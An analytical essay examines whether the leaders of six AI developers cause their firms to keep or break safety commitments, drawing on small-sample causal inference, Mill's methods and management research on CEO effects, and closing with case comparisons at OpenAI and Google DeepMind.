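Someone who tries ten irrelevant traits will probably find one that seems to explain the breaches perfectly, and even seven traits make this more likely than not. The traits in the table are not independent, which reduces the risk. If all ten divided the firms in the same way, the chance would fall back to 10%. But any trait that matched would then match along with the other nine, and we could not tell which one mattered.

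### Why passing the test would not be enough

More firms or finer measurements would make a perfect match by chance less likely. There are 126 ways to split nine firms into groups of four and five, so the probability of a perfect chance match falls below 1%. There are 720 ways to rank six firms from best to worst, so two complete rankings would be very unlikely to match perfectly by chance, but nobody can rank leaders' concern that precisely.

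Neither improvement addresses confounding. The calculation assumes that if leaders have no effect, every arrangement of leaders and records is equally likely. Assigning leaders to firms at random would justify that assumption, but founders, boards and investors chose them for reasons that may also affect how the firms behave.

Suppose customers alone determine whether firms keep their safety commitments. Banks and hospitals check whether their suppliers keep their promises, so firms that sell to them do, and firms that rely on advertising don't. Banks and hospitals also prefer executives who speak seriously about risk, so their suppliers hire such people. These executives would then lead all the firms that keep their commitments and none of the firms that break them, even though replacing any firm's leader would not change its record (in the earlier notation, Y(A, s) = Y(B, s) in every firm).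 Comparing 600 firms instead of six would almost rule out a chance match, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the leaders caused it.

The usual remedy is to hold the other factors constant with a statistical model. We would code each column of the table as one number and fit an equation that predicts a firm's record from those numbers. The equation would have six unknowns for six firms: one coefficient for the leader, four for the other columns and one for the baseline. Unless some columns duplicate each other, it would fit any set of records perfectly, even six random numbers. If some columns do duplicate each other, as funding and product mix nearly do, we cannot tell from the data how much each one contributes. We could leave out a few columns, but only by assuming in advance that they don't matter.

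### Mill's methods and Lieberson's objections

Researchers who study a handful of countries, revolutions or companies often use two non-statistical methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). In the method of agreement, they take several cases with the same outcome and look for the one circumstance they all share. In the method of difference, they take two cases with different outcomes and look for the one circumstance that differs between them.

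Both methods need cases that rarely occur. The method of difference requires two AI developers that are alike in everything but their leader, and the table contains no such pair. Mill himself doubted that his methods would work on societies. He imagined judging a trade policy by comparing two nations that differed only in that policy, and objected that nations so alike would have adopted the same policy. Similarly, two AI firms with the same founders, investors, products and history would probably have ended up with similar leaders.

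The sociologist Stanley Lieberson raised further objections in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991). In one example, two drunk drivers each run a red light. One hits a car coming from the side street, and the other crosses an empty junction safely. By the method of difference, the car from the side street caused the accident, while drink and the red light are ruled out because they were present in both cases. Lieberson argued that Mill's methods fail in this way because they depend on four assumptions that cannot be checked by comparing a small number of cases.

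The first is that each outcome has only one cause. Suppose one firm breaks a promise because its leader doesn't care about it, and another because it is running out of money. Someone using the method of agreement would reject both causes, because neither is present in both firms, and would attribute the broken promises to something irrelevant that the firms happen to share.

Mill's methods also don't account for chance. If two identical firms each have an independent 30% chance of breaking a promise in a given year, the probability that exactly one does is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. In those years, an observer using the method of difference would attribute the broken promise to whatever distinguished the two firms, such as the name of the chief executive, even though the difference in outcome was due to chance.

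Causes can also interact, which makes them harder to separate. A leader who worries about safety may hold a model back only if he has voting control, so that investors cannot dismiss him. Neither worry nor voting control would then have any effect alone. Someone who compared a worried leader with an unworried one, in two firms where investors could dismiss either, would wrongly conclude that worry makes no difference.

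Finally, Mill's methods require every entry in the table to be correct, and some of ours are doubtful. Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, but he reports to Alphabet's chief executive, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could stop a deployment independently of the executives. In 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman to run its consumer AI business, shortly after he had published a book warning about the technology. If we counted him as Microsoft's leader, Zuckerberg would be the only one of the six who was not risk-concerned. The firms' safety records also vary over time. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the institute's index, Zuckerberg's Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though neither changed leaders, so which of the two appeared safer depended on the edition used.

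### What six firms can refute

Defenders of case studies accept much of this but argue that small comparisons can still refute certain claims. Jukka Savolainen replied to Lieberson along these lines in *The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples* (1994), and James Mahoney explained the reasoning in *Strategies of Causal Inference in Small-N Analysis* (2000). A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome occurs whenever the condition is present. One clear counterexample refutes a claim that a condition is necessary, or a claim that it is sufficient.

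One such claim is that having a leader who worries about AI risk is enough to make a firm keep its commitments. This is false, because Musk had warned about AI for years before xAI's breach in August 2025. We can reject the claim from this case alone, without comparing xAI to other firms or estimating probabilities.

A risk-concerned leader was neither necessary nor sufficient for a firm to promise to stop developing a model that it could not make safe. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also in those of Meta and Microsoft, which had no such leader. Of the six firms, only xAI had no such conditions, although its leader, Musk, was concerned about risk.

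Explanations based on incentives can fail in the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened their pledges to pause, so a firm doesn't have to be behind to weaken its safety promises. Being a benefit corporation with independent trustees, which some may hope would protect a firm's pledges from commercial pressure, is not enough to guarantee that it keeps them. Anthropic had that structure when it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

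These results are secure, but they don't refute the claim that a worried leader makes breaches less likely, which is probably what most people who emphasise leadership mean. Someone could also defend the stronger claim by arguing that Musk was never really worried, so it helps to define concern by what a leader said beforehand. If we inferred a leader's sincerity from his firm's conduct, every breach would prove that the leader was insincere, and no evidence could count against the claim.

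### Firms that react to each other

Each of the six firms watches the others and adjusts its behaviour, so their records are not the separate pieces of evidence we have treated them as so far. Statisticians call it interference when what happens in one case changes the outcome in another. A firm's situation includes what its rivals do, and they may respond to its leader, so we cannot write its conduct simply as Y(leader, situation). Even in principle, we cannot replace the leader and keep everything else fixed unless we also decide whether the rivals are allowed to react.

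The firms react to one another in nearly every column of the table. Even their leaders' stated views are not independent. In September 2026, Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call for slower development, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). OpenAI tried to complete a funding round of about $30 billion before Anthropic's listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). When OpenAI announced plans to become a benefit corporation, it pointed out that this had become the standard form for its competitors. Some firms' pause pledges include conditions about their rivals' conduct.

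Anthropic's statements about whether it would slow down alone are hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz understood its prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business pressure. If the prospectus is the better guide, Anthropic's pace depends partly on decisions by Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk.

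Money ties the firms together as well. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 reorganisation, and in November 2026 both Microsoft and Google bought shares in Anthropic through a private placement. xAI's funding now depends heavily on the success of Anthropic, one of its main competitors. In May 2026, Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reported that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. By October, the deal had grown to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, and up to $120.5 billion in total, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). By comparison, SpaceX's entire AI division took in $818 million in the first three months of the year, or about $270 million a month.

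Reactions like these can bias a comparison in either direction. Suppose two firms, P and Q, would each break 40% of their promises under ordinary leaders. A more careful leader takes over P and reduces its share to 20%, so the true effect on P is 20 percentage points. Customers are impressed, and Q copies some of P's practices, lowering its own share to 30%. An observer comparing the two firms would see a difference of only 10 points, half the true effect. But Q might instead take advantage of P's caution by rushing out products to win P's customers, and break 50% of its promises. The observer would then see a difference of 30 points, one and a half times the true effect.

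Interference also makes a perfect match with leaders' views more likely to occur by chance. The figure of 1/20 is correct only if all 20 ways to distribute three good records among six firms are equally likely. If two of the firms always behave alike, because one copies the other or both follow the same partner, they cannot have different records. That leaves eight arrangements, four in which the pair and one other firm have good records and four in which three of the other firms do, so the chance of a perfect match is one in eight. With two such pairs, the three good records must belong to one pair and one of the two remaining firms. That leaves four arrangements, and the chance of a perfect match is 25%, compared with 5% without interference.

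## What research on other organisations finds about the effect of leaders

Six AI developers are too few to show how much leaders matter, but researchers have studied the same question in hundreds of ordinary companies and most of the world's countries. Their findings give a rough idea of how much difference leaders usually make and show how easily researchers can mistake luck for leadership, but they don't establish whether Altman or Musk made a difference. Published estimates of chief executives' effect range from almost nothing to more than a third of the variation in company results, and much of the disagreement is about method.

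### Variation that coincides with chief executives

The oldest method, variance decomposition, measures how much of the variation in companies' results coincides with who was in charge. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor first applied it to chief executives in 1972. A typical study takes each company's return on assets (its profit as a share of everything it owns) for each of about 20 years. The researchers first estimate how much of the variation is associated with the calendar year, since a recession hurts almost every company, and then how much is associated with the industry and the company. Finally, they add a separate average for each chief executive and call the extra variation these averages account for the CEO effect.

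Suppose a company earns 4% a year on average, but 6% under its first chief executive and 2% under its second. If the economy and the industry don't explain the change, the method attributes the two points above average to the first executive and the two points below to the second.

Most estimates of the CEO effect are near 15%, according to *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017). This is the share of the variance in company results (the average squared distance from the mean) that CEOs account for, not the share of profit they produce. An executive one standard deviation better than average would therefore raise results by √0.15, or about 0.4, of their overall standard deviation.

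Some of that share is bound to be luck. Imagine a company whose profits are entirely random and whose two chief executives each serve three years. One of them will almost certainly have the better average, and the method will credit the difference to them. If each year's result is independent of the last, the share of variation that k leaders over n years will seem to explain is, on average,

(k − 1) / (n − 1),

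which in this case is 1/5, or 20%.

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza measured this problem by replacing companies' real profits with random numbers. In the real data, the CEO effect, or the share of variation in performance attributed to CEOs, was 17.7%. In the random data it averaged 13.3%, although it should have been zero. To be cautious, he subtracted the top of the range for the random data, 13.8%, from 17.7%, which left 3.9%. He concluded that a CEO effect of only 3.9 to 5.0% could be clearly distinguished from chance.

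Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise on 1,399 US companies with 3,627 chief executives. They got 18.0% from real profits and 11.0% from random numbers. The formula above predicts the 11.0%. The method uses 20,348 yearly results and estimates 2,228 more averages for executives than for companies (3,627 − 1,399), and 2,228 / (20,348 − 1) is 11.0%.

Quigley and Graffin argued that Fitza had overstated the role of chance, and the arithmetic supports this. All the variation in the random data is luck, but only about 54% of the variation in the real data remains unexplained after correcting for the number of averages. Luck should therefore add about 6 percentage points to the real CEO effect, not 11, leaving about 12%. Adjusted R², the standard corrected measure, gives a similar result, with a CEO effect of 13.0% for real profits and zero for random numbers. They also used multilevel modelling,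 which estimates how widely executives differ without fitting a separate average to each. It gave 21.8% for real profits and 0.1% for random numbers.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use. The random numbers in the earlier tests were unrealistic in one respect, because each year's number was independent of the last. A successful product can raise a company's profits for five years. If most of those years fall under one CEO, she will get the credit even if her predecessor developed the product.

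Quigley and Graffin acknowledge this kind of luck but expect it to cancel out, since it can make an excellent executive look ordinary as easily as it makes an ordinary one look excellent. That is true of individuals, but it is not true of the total. If luck is unrelated to ability, then

variance of measured performance = variance due to ability + variance due to luck,

so lasting luck raises the measured CEO effect on average. A figure of 15% or 20% contains an unknown amount of it.

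The order of the steps also matters. When Quigley and Graffin accounted for executives before years, industries and companies, the CEO effect rose from 18.0% to 52.8%. Much of the variation could be due to either the company or its executives, and the method attributes it to whichever comes first. If a company has had only one chief executive, its average and the executive's are the same number, so researchers drop such companies from the data, which would exclude most AI developers.

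### Executives who change firms

Researchers can separate leaders from firms by following people who have worked at more than one. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, found slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large US companies between 1969 and 1999. About 600 companies were involved, and 117 of the managers had moved from one chief executive's post to another. The model for each company's policy in each year was, in words,

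policy = company's average + year's average + current circumstances + manager's style + remainder.

A manager's style, in this sense, is the difference seen at both companies when she works there. If the first borrows more than usual while she is there, and the second also borrows more once she arrives, the model attributes the extra borrowing to her.

Adding managers' styles improved the model's fit for most policies. Adjusted R² rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, from 65% to 72% for dividends and from 72% to 77% for return on assets. Styles also seemed to persist from one company to the next. If a manager's first company had one point more debt than the model predicted, her second tended to have 0.4 points more than predicted.

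The second company may already have been changing when it hired the manager. To test this, Bertrand and Schoar repeated their analysis as if every manager had arrived three years earlier. The relationship almost vanished, with the figure for debt falling from 0.4 to 0.02, so the changes generally came after the manager did. However, a board that wants to borrow more may first hire someone who likes borrowing, and the change would then follow the hire even though the board already wanted it. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that companies do not choose executives at random and say they were not trying to estimate a causal effect.

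Later work casts doubt on whether these styles exist. *Revisiting managerial “style”* (2023) reports that an attempt to replicate a leading study of this type produced different and usually weaker results. The researchers then scrambled the data so that managers were no longer matched to the companies they had worked for, and the results were about as strong as with the real data. This suggests that the improvement in fit may come largely from adding hundreds of extra averages to the model. Those extra averages are less able to explain the link between a manager's first and second employer, but *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that managers did not carry their styles from one employer to the next.

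### Leaders who die or retire

A firm usually changes its leader for a reason, and the same reason may change its policy, which makes the leader's own effect hard to isolate. A leader's sudden death avoids much of this problem because nobody chose when it happened. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment. According to *Natural Experiments in Leadership Research* (Sieweke and Santoni, 2020), the event must affect people or organisations at random or nearly so, and they must not know about it beforehand or be able to choose whether it affects them.

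In the best-known study of this kind, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) identified 57 national leaders who had died unexpectedly in office, from accidents or illness, among 130 countries since 1945. According to Berry and Fowler's *Leadership or luck?* (2021), Jones and Olken compared economic growth in a leader's last two years with growth in the successor's first two, and tested whether it changed by more than usual in either direction. They did not average the changes, because improvements under better successors could have cancelled out declines under worse ones even if leaders mattered enormously. Growth changed by more than usual in autocracies but not in democracies.

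A leader's death can also affect a country in ways unrelated to the successor's ability. Timothy Besley and colleagues found that annual growth was 0.2 percentage points lower on average in the five years after such a death. If a death only replaced one leader with another at random, average growth should hardly change, so disruption probably explains some of the fall. Jones and Olken tried leaving out the first year or two after each death, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

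Fee and colleagues applied the same idea to chief executives in a large sample of US-listed companies. They treated a departure as exogenous if the executive died, had a health problem or retired at a normal age. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but the changes after all other departures were abnormally large.

This pattern shows a problem with comparing a firm before and after it replaces its leader. Boards often decide to change the leader and the strategy together, so anyone who makes a simple comparison will credit the new leader with the effects of both decisions. But Fee and colleagues did not conclude that the new leader was irrelevant. The changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards look for someone whose style will produce the change they want. If so, the leader does cause the change,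 though the board intended it.

The finding about exogenous departures also covers only the successors that boards choose. A board that loses its chief executive to a heart attack may look for someone similar. If policy then stays the same, Y(A, s) is close to Y(B, s) when B is the successor the board would pick, but a very different B might have changed policy a great deal. Boards are more likely to choose a similar successor after a retirement than after a death, because they can see a retirement coming and may spend years preparing someone who will carry on as before.

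### Reshuffling leaders' terms

Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler designed a test that deals directly with lasting luck. They keep a company's results in their real order and shuffle the leaders. The test has four steps:

1. Give each leader an average and measure how well these averages fit the results, using R², the share of variation they explain.
2. Put each company's leaders in a random order, keeping the length of each leader's term the same.
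3. Measure the fit again.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often a random order fits better than the real one.

Suppose a company's results over three years are 10, 10 and 4, and that leader A ran it for the first two years and leader B for the third. Each leader's average matches her results exactly, so R² is 1. If we swap them, B gets the first year and A gets the last two. A's average is now 7, which is 3 away from both of her results, and R² falls to 0.25. The real order fits better, as it should if A and B differ. But there are only two possible orders, so the real one would fit better half the time by chance. The test therefore needs many leaders. Their terms must also vary in length, because if A and B had each served two years, swapping them would leave the fit unchanged.

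Shuffling the leaders preserves any trend or run of luck in the results, so these inflate the fit for the shuffled order as much as for the real one. Giving each US mayor an average seems to explain 60.8% of the variation in local employment, but the same method explains 60.6% when mayors are matched to the wrong years. Adjusted R² does not solve the problem, because it is still 52.5% for the shuffled mayors.

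Berry and Fowler ran the test on nearly 600 large US companies, using data from 1970 to 2015, for nine outcomes including cash flow, investment, debt and return on assets. Chief executives had a statistically significant effect on only one, the amount of cash the company held. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result 37% of the time even if executives had no effect.

The same test did find effects for coaches in football, basketball, baseball and hockey, and for national leaders. A national leader one standard deviation above average added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The test can therefore detect leaders who matter, which makes the result for companies more informative.

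How small an effect could it have missed? In simulations, the test reliably found leader effects in most settings once they explained 15% of the variation, but Berry and Fowler's percentages are not on the same scale as the CEO effects above. In their example, leader effects have one-ninth of the standard deviation of luck, and they describe this as a tenth of the variation. As a share of variance it is

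(1/9)² / (1 + (1/9)²) = 1/82,

or about 1%. By the same conversion, their 15% is about 3% of the variance. The simulations assumed that luck does not last from year to year, so the test is probably less sensitive on real company data. Even so, a true CEO effect of 15 or 20% of the variance ought to have shown up in more than one outcome out of nine.

Berry and Fowler offer two explanations for the weak result. Chief executives may not matter, or companies may be so good at hiring and motivating them that most perform about equally well. If the second explanation is right, replacing a chief executive with a random member of the public could be disastrous, even though replacing her with another qualified candidate would change little.

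### Social responsibility as a closer comparison

Leaders' effect on profit may be a poor guide to their effect on safety policy, because profit depends on customers, rivals, interest rates and other things a chief executive cannot control, whereas she can approve a safety framework directly. Berry and Fowler's results for US state governors fit this idea. Governors affected state revenue, which they can influence through tax policy, but had no detectable effect on employment or income. The results for companies fit it less well, because several of the nine outcomes, such as investment and advertising, are also decisions that executives make fairly directly.

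Corporate social responsibility, meaning what a company does for its staff, community or the environment beyond what the law requires, is closer to safety policy. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) studied 1,199 chief executives at 819 US companies between 1993 and 2015, using ratings that count a company's strengths and subtract its failings. Chief executives accounted for 29.8% of the variance in these ratings, and for 30.3% in a smaller sample with ratings from another provider.

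These figures come from a newer method that compares executives with their predecessors instead of with the company's long-run average. Suppose three successive chief executives score 5, 10 and 12. The company's average is 9, so the usual method credits the second executive with 1 point. The newer method credits her with 5, the difference between her score and her predecessor's. This is fairer to an executive who turned a company around and whose successors kept up her work, but it credits her with any improvement that would have happened anyway during her term.

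Wernicke and colleagues also tried the older methods, which gave smaller figures. We can compare these figures with the estimates for return on assets. The first two estimates come from Quigley and Graffin, and the third comes from a 2014 study by Donald Hambrick and Timothy Quigley, who developed the newer method.

| Method | CEO effect on return on assets | CEO effect on social responsibility |
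|---|---|---|
| Variance decomposition | 18.0% (13.0% adjusted) | 12.7% |
| Multilevel modelling | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| Comparison with predecessor | 38.5% | 29.8% |

If executives had more influence over nearer outcomes, the numbers in the right-hand column should be larger. Instead, the right-hand number is clearly smaller in the last row and about the same in the others. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that chief executives matter more for social responsibility than for profit. The choice of method affects the results more than the choice of outcome does. When Wernicke and colleagues counted only what executives carried from one company to another, as Bertrand and Schoar had, the CEO effect on social responsibility was 6.8%, although only 48 executives in that sample had moved.

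Wernicke and colleagues also looked at 359 departures caused by death, ill health or ordinary retirement, and the CEO effect was still 26.9%. They take this as evidence that boards were not simply changing executives and policies together. The result helps to rule that out, but not lasting luck. Fee and colleagues compared the changes after a departure with the changes that companies normally go through, but Wernicke and colleagues did not, so some of the 26.9% could be ordinary drift that would have occurred under any executive.

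When Wernicke and colleagues separated good conduct from bad, chief executives accounted for less of the variation in bad conduct (21.2%) than in good conduct, and the industry accounted for more. A breach of a safety commitment is more like the bad conduct in these ratings than the good. The ratings may therefore be better evidence of whether a leader will start a safety programme than of whether she will keep to it when it becomes expensive.

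### Room to act and unusual leaders

An average across hundreds of companies could hide a few leaders who matter a great deal. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed in 1987 that a leader's influence depends on managerial discretion, the range of choices open to her. Discretion varies with the industry, the company and the leader's own psychology. For example, spare cash increases it and heavy regulation reduces it.

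Wernicke and colleagues found some support for this theory, though the differences were small. The CEO effect on social responsibility was 32.7% in industries with high discretion and 27.0% in those with low discretion. It was 32.9% for executives who inherited ample resources and 27.0% for those who did not.

Studies of countries suggest larger differences, though their findings conflict. Berry and Fowler, like Jones and Olken, found little evidence that leaders affect growth in countries that were always democracies. They found clear evidence in countries that had moved between democracy and autocracy, and somewhat weaker evidence in countries that were always autocracies. William Easterly and Steven Pennings, using another method, found that leaders matter at least as much in democracies as in autocracies.

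By these standards, the heads of AI developers have a lot of discretion over the text of their safety frameworks, because the law leaves most of the content to them and a paragraph takes almost no effort to write. They have less discretion over whether to hold back a finished model, because a delay can reduce revenue and investors' confidence. We should therefore expect leaders to differ more in what they promise than in how they behave when keeping a promise would hurt the business.

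Leaders' discretion also varies among the firms. Zuckerberg can afford to delay a model because of Meta's advertising profits, and his voting control prevents anyone from dismissing him for it. Musk also has voting control but much less money to spare, and Altman lacks voting control.

Gautam Mukunda argues in *Indispensable* (2012) that how leaders got the job also affects how much they matter. A political party or a large company may watch its candidates for decades and reject the unusual ones. Those who remain are much alike, so it makes little difference which of them wins. A leader who skips this filtering may be far better or far worse than those who went through it.

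For example, suppose that potential leaders would break between 0% and 60% of their firm's promises, but a careful board appoints only those who would break between 20% and 30%. Replacing the leader can then change the rate by at most 10 percentage points. If people can become leader without the board's approval, replacing the leader could change it by up to 60 points. Berry and Fowler's second explanation for their weak result corresponds to the first case, in which candidates are filtered before appointment.

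Most of the leaders in AI look unfiltered. Amodei, Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Hassabis all founded or co-founded the companies that made them leaders in the field, rather than rising through the ranks under a board's supervision. Nadella is the clear exception, since he worked at Microsoft for more than 20 years before he became chief executive.

However, founders are also filtered. Investors gave billions of dollars to only a few of the many people who wanted to build advanced AI, and researchers choose whom to work for. If investors favour founders who release products quickly, the leading founders may share a preference for speed, the trait most relevant to breaches of safety commitments, even if their personalities differ. Mukunda's theory also predicts only that unfiltered leaders will vary more. It gives no reason to expect them to be more careful or more reckless than the average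 executive.

The company studies provide little evidence about founders either way. Wernicke and colleagues included only executives who had taken over from someone else, Quigley and Graffin dropped companies that had only one chief executive, and Bertrand and Schoar's method depends on managers who changed employers. The weak results for hired executives therefore don't show that Musk or Amodei hardly matters. A founder's effect on safety policy could plausibly be much larger than a typical chief executive's effect on profit, but none of these studies measured it.

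### What AI developers can supply

The same methods can't show how much leaders matter at AI developers, because there are too few firms and their leaders have stayed too long.

| Design | What it requires | What AI developers supply |
|---|---|---|
| Variance decomposition | Many firms, each with at least two leaders, and a yearly measure of conduct | About six firms, most with one leader since the first safety frameworks in 2023 |
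| Comparison with predecessor | Leaders who took over from someone else, with records from before they arrived | Mostly founders, and no frameworks from before 2023 |
| Executives who change firms | Many people who held senior posts at two firms for several years each | Some executives have moved, but few had the final say at both firms |
| Exogenous departures | Deaths, illnesses or ordinary retirements, with records from before and after | None among the current leaders of the six firms |
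| Reshuffling leaders' terms | Many leaders, with terms of different lengths | Only one possible order at most firms |

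## Comparing a firm before and after a change of leader

AI developers have changed leaders too rarely for large statistical studies, but a single change can still be informative because most of the firm's staff, products and investors stay the same. Comparing the firm's conduct before and after therefore comes closer to Y(A, s) − Y(B, s) than comparing Anthropic with Meta does. Of the six firms, only Google DeepMind has replaced its chief executive for longer than a few days since the first safety commitments in 2023. Others have changed their boards, their safety leads or the heads of their AI divisions, and observers often treat these changes as equivalent.

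### Difference in differences

Suppose a firm broke 20% of its promises in the year before it replaced its leader and 35% in the year after. The new leader may have had nothing to do with the rise, because competition may have intensified for everyone. If firms that kept their leaders went from 25% to 30% over the same period, we can subtract their 5 points from the firm's 15 and attribute the remaining 10 to the change of leader. Economists call this method difference in differences:

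effect = (T after − T before) − (C after − C before),

where T is the firm that changed leaders and C is the average of the firms that did not. T and C can start at different levels, because the method compares only how much each changed.

The method assumes that T's conduct would have changed in parallel with that of the other firms if T had kept its leader, and that nothing else affecting T's conduct changed at the switch. The second assumption fails when a board replaces the strategy along with the leader, as boards often do.

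The assumption of parallel movement fails when a bad spell leads to the change of leader. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter found that people who enrolled in American job-training programmes had usually just suffered a fall in earnings. Some of them would have recovered without training, so a simple comparison with other workers made the programmes look better than they were. Similarly, if a failed product tempts a firm to cut corners on safety and also leads it to replace its leader, the temptation may fade as the firm recovers, whoever is in charge.

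Small numbers are a problem even if both assumptions hold. Suppose every firm breaks a quarter of its promises, and each of the four figures in the formula rests on four promises. The standard error of the result, which is roughly how far chance alone will move it from the truth, is

√(4 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 4) ≈ 0.43,

or 43 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points would take 75 promises behind each figure. We could instead ask whether the firm that switched changed more than the others did. But if the switch had no effect, each of six firms would be equally likely to show the largest change, so even the most striking result would occur by chance one time in six.

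The commitments also have to be the same before and after the change of leader. The most useful early ones are the White House commitments of July 2023, which included a promise to publish a report on each significant new model. Wang and colleagues explain that these commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time (such as GPT-4 or, for images, DALL-E 2), so few releases qualified.

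### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him later left the board, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book about the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about Altman's management, but she was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, also signed it, although he had told Altman he was fired.

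OpenAI came close to running the experiment we would like to see when Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, served as interim chief executive for about two days. Two months before the board appointed him, Shear had said publicly that AI development should slow down a great deal. He would have faced the same investors, rivals and products as Altman, so his decisions would have been direct evidence of Y(B, s) for a risk-concerned B. But he left before he had a model to release or hold back.

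Altman ran OpenAI before and after November, and the lasting change was to the board, so comparing the two periods cannot show what difference he made. It might show what happened when the people who could overrule him lost a power struggle. If we count the old directors as part of OpenAI's leadership because they could dismiss him, the leadership did change, and Altman's share of it grew.

There are very few commitments to compare. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), so it had no framework to breach before Altman's dismissal. It had made the White House commitments only 119 days before the dismissal. In that time it released one model that those commitments clearly covered, the image generator DALL-E 3, and published a report on it. They may also have covered GPT-4 Turbo, which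 OpenAI released 11 days before the dismissal without a separate report. In the 119 days after Altman's return, OpenAI released no model that they clearly covered.

A comparison over a longer period would include more releases, but also more changes to the company. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving its nonprofit foundation with a 26% stake. Fortune (2026) reports that the mission statement in OpenAI's 2025 tax filing no longer mentions safety. If OpenAI's conduct in 2026 differs from its conduct in 2023, the events of one week in November 2023 are only one of many possible reasons.

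One of OpenAI's promises applied both before and after Altman's dismissal. In July 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team, which would work on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had existed from the start.

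This is the closest we have to a before-and-after measurement of how well OpenAI kept a promise, and it suggests that the company kept this one less well after the old board lost. However, the team had also lost Sutskever, who led it and never returned to work after the dismissal. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. Either a weaker board or the loss of Sutskever's influence would have led to the same shortage. We also don't know how much computing power rival firms gave their safety teams in the same months, so we can't subtract any change that happened across the industry.

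It is unclear when OpenAI broke even this promise. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the second reading, OpenAI would have had until 2027 to keep the promise, although it disbanded the team in May 2024.

### The safety leads who left in 2024

Sutskever formally left OpenAI that month, and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. One could test whether senior safety staff restrain a company by checking whether OpenAI kept fewer promises after these departures.

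But the departures were probably in large part a result of the company's decline. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months before he left, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the researchers, said he quit because he had lost trust in the company's leadership. Remarks quoted by Fortune (2025) show that Sutskever and Murati already doubted in 2023 that Altman should lead the company to human-level AI. If people resign because a firm is getting worse, anyone who compares its conduct before and after they resign will mistake a decline that was already under way for an effect of their absence.

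Leike then joined Anthropic, which makes Anthropic a poor comparison. Suppose that losing him made OpenAI's record 5 points worse and that gaining him made Anthropic's 5 points better. The difference-in-differences estimate would be 10 points, twice the effect on OpenAI.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before it announced Sutskever's departure, and published the safety report in August. When it released an early version of its next major model, o1, in September, it published the report the same day. Surprisingly, OpenAI reported faster after its safety leads had gone, but one release on each side is very weak evidence that its reporting improved. The White House commitments also set no deadline for the reports.

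Outsiders may also have become better at detecting breaches at about the same time. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing their shares. Altman said he had not known about the threat, that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that the company was changing its paperwork. If former employees have spoken more freely since then, OpenAI's breach record will look worse after May 2024 even if its conduct did not change.

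### Google DeepMind's merger and its new head

Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Google made the White House commitments that July and released its first safety framework in May 2024. It had no relevant promises to keep before the merger, so its compliance before and after the change of leader cannot be compared.

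The change in August 2026 is more promising. According to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), Hassabis stepped down as chief executive after model delays and a series of prominent departures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as its senior vice-president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Google had a safety framework before and after the change, and the leaders of the other five firms stayed in place. California's law on safety frameworks was in force throughout 2026.

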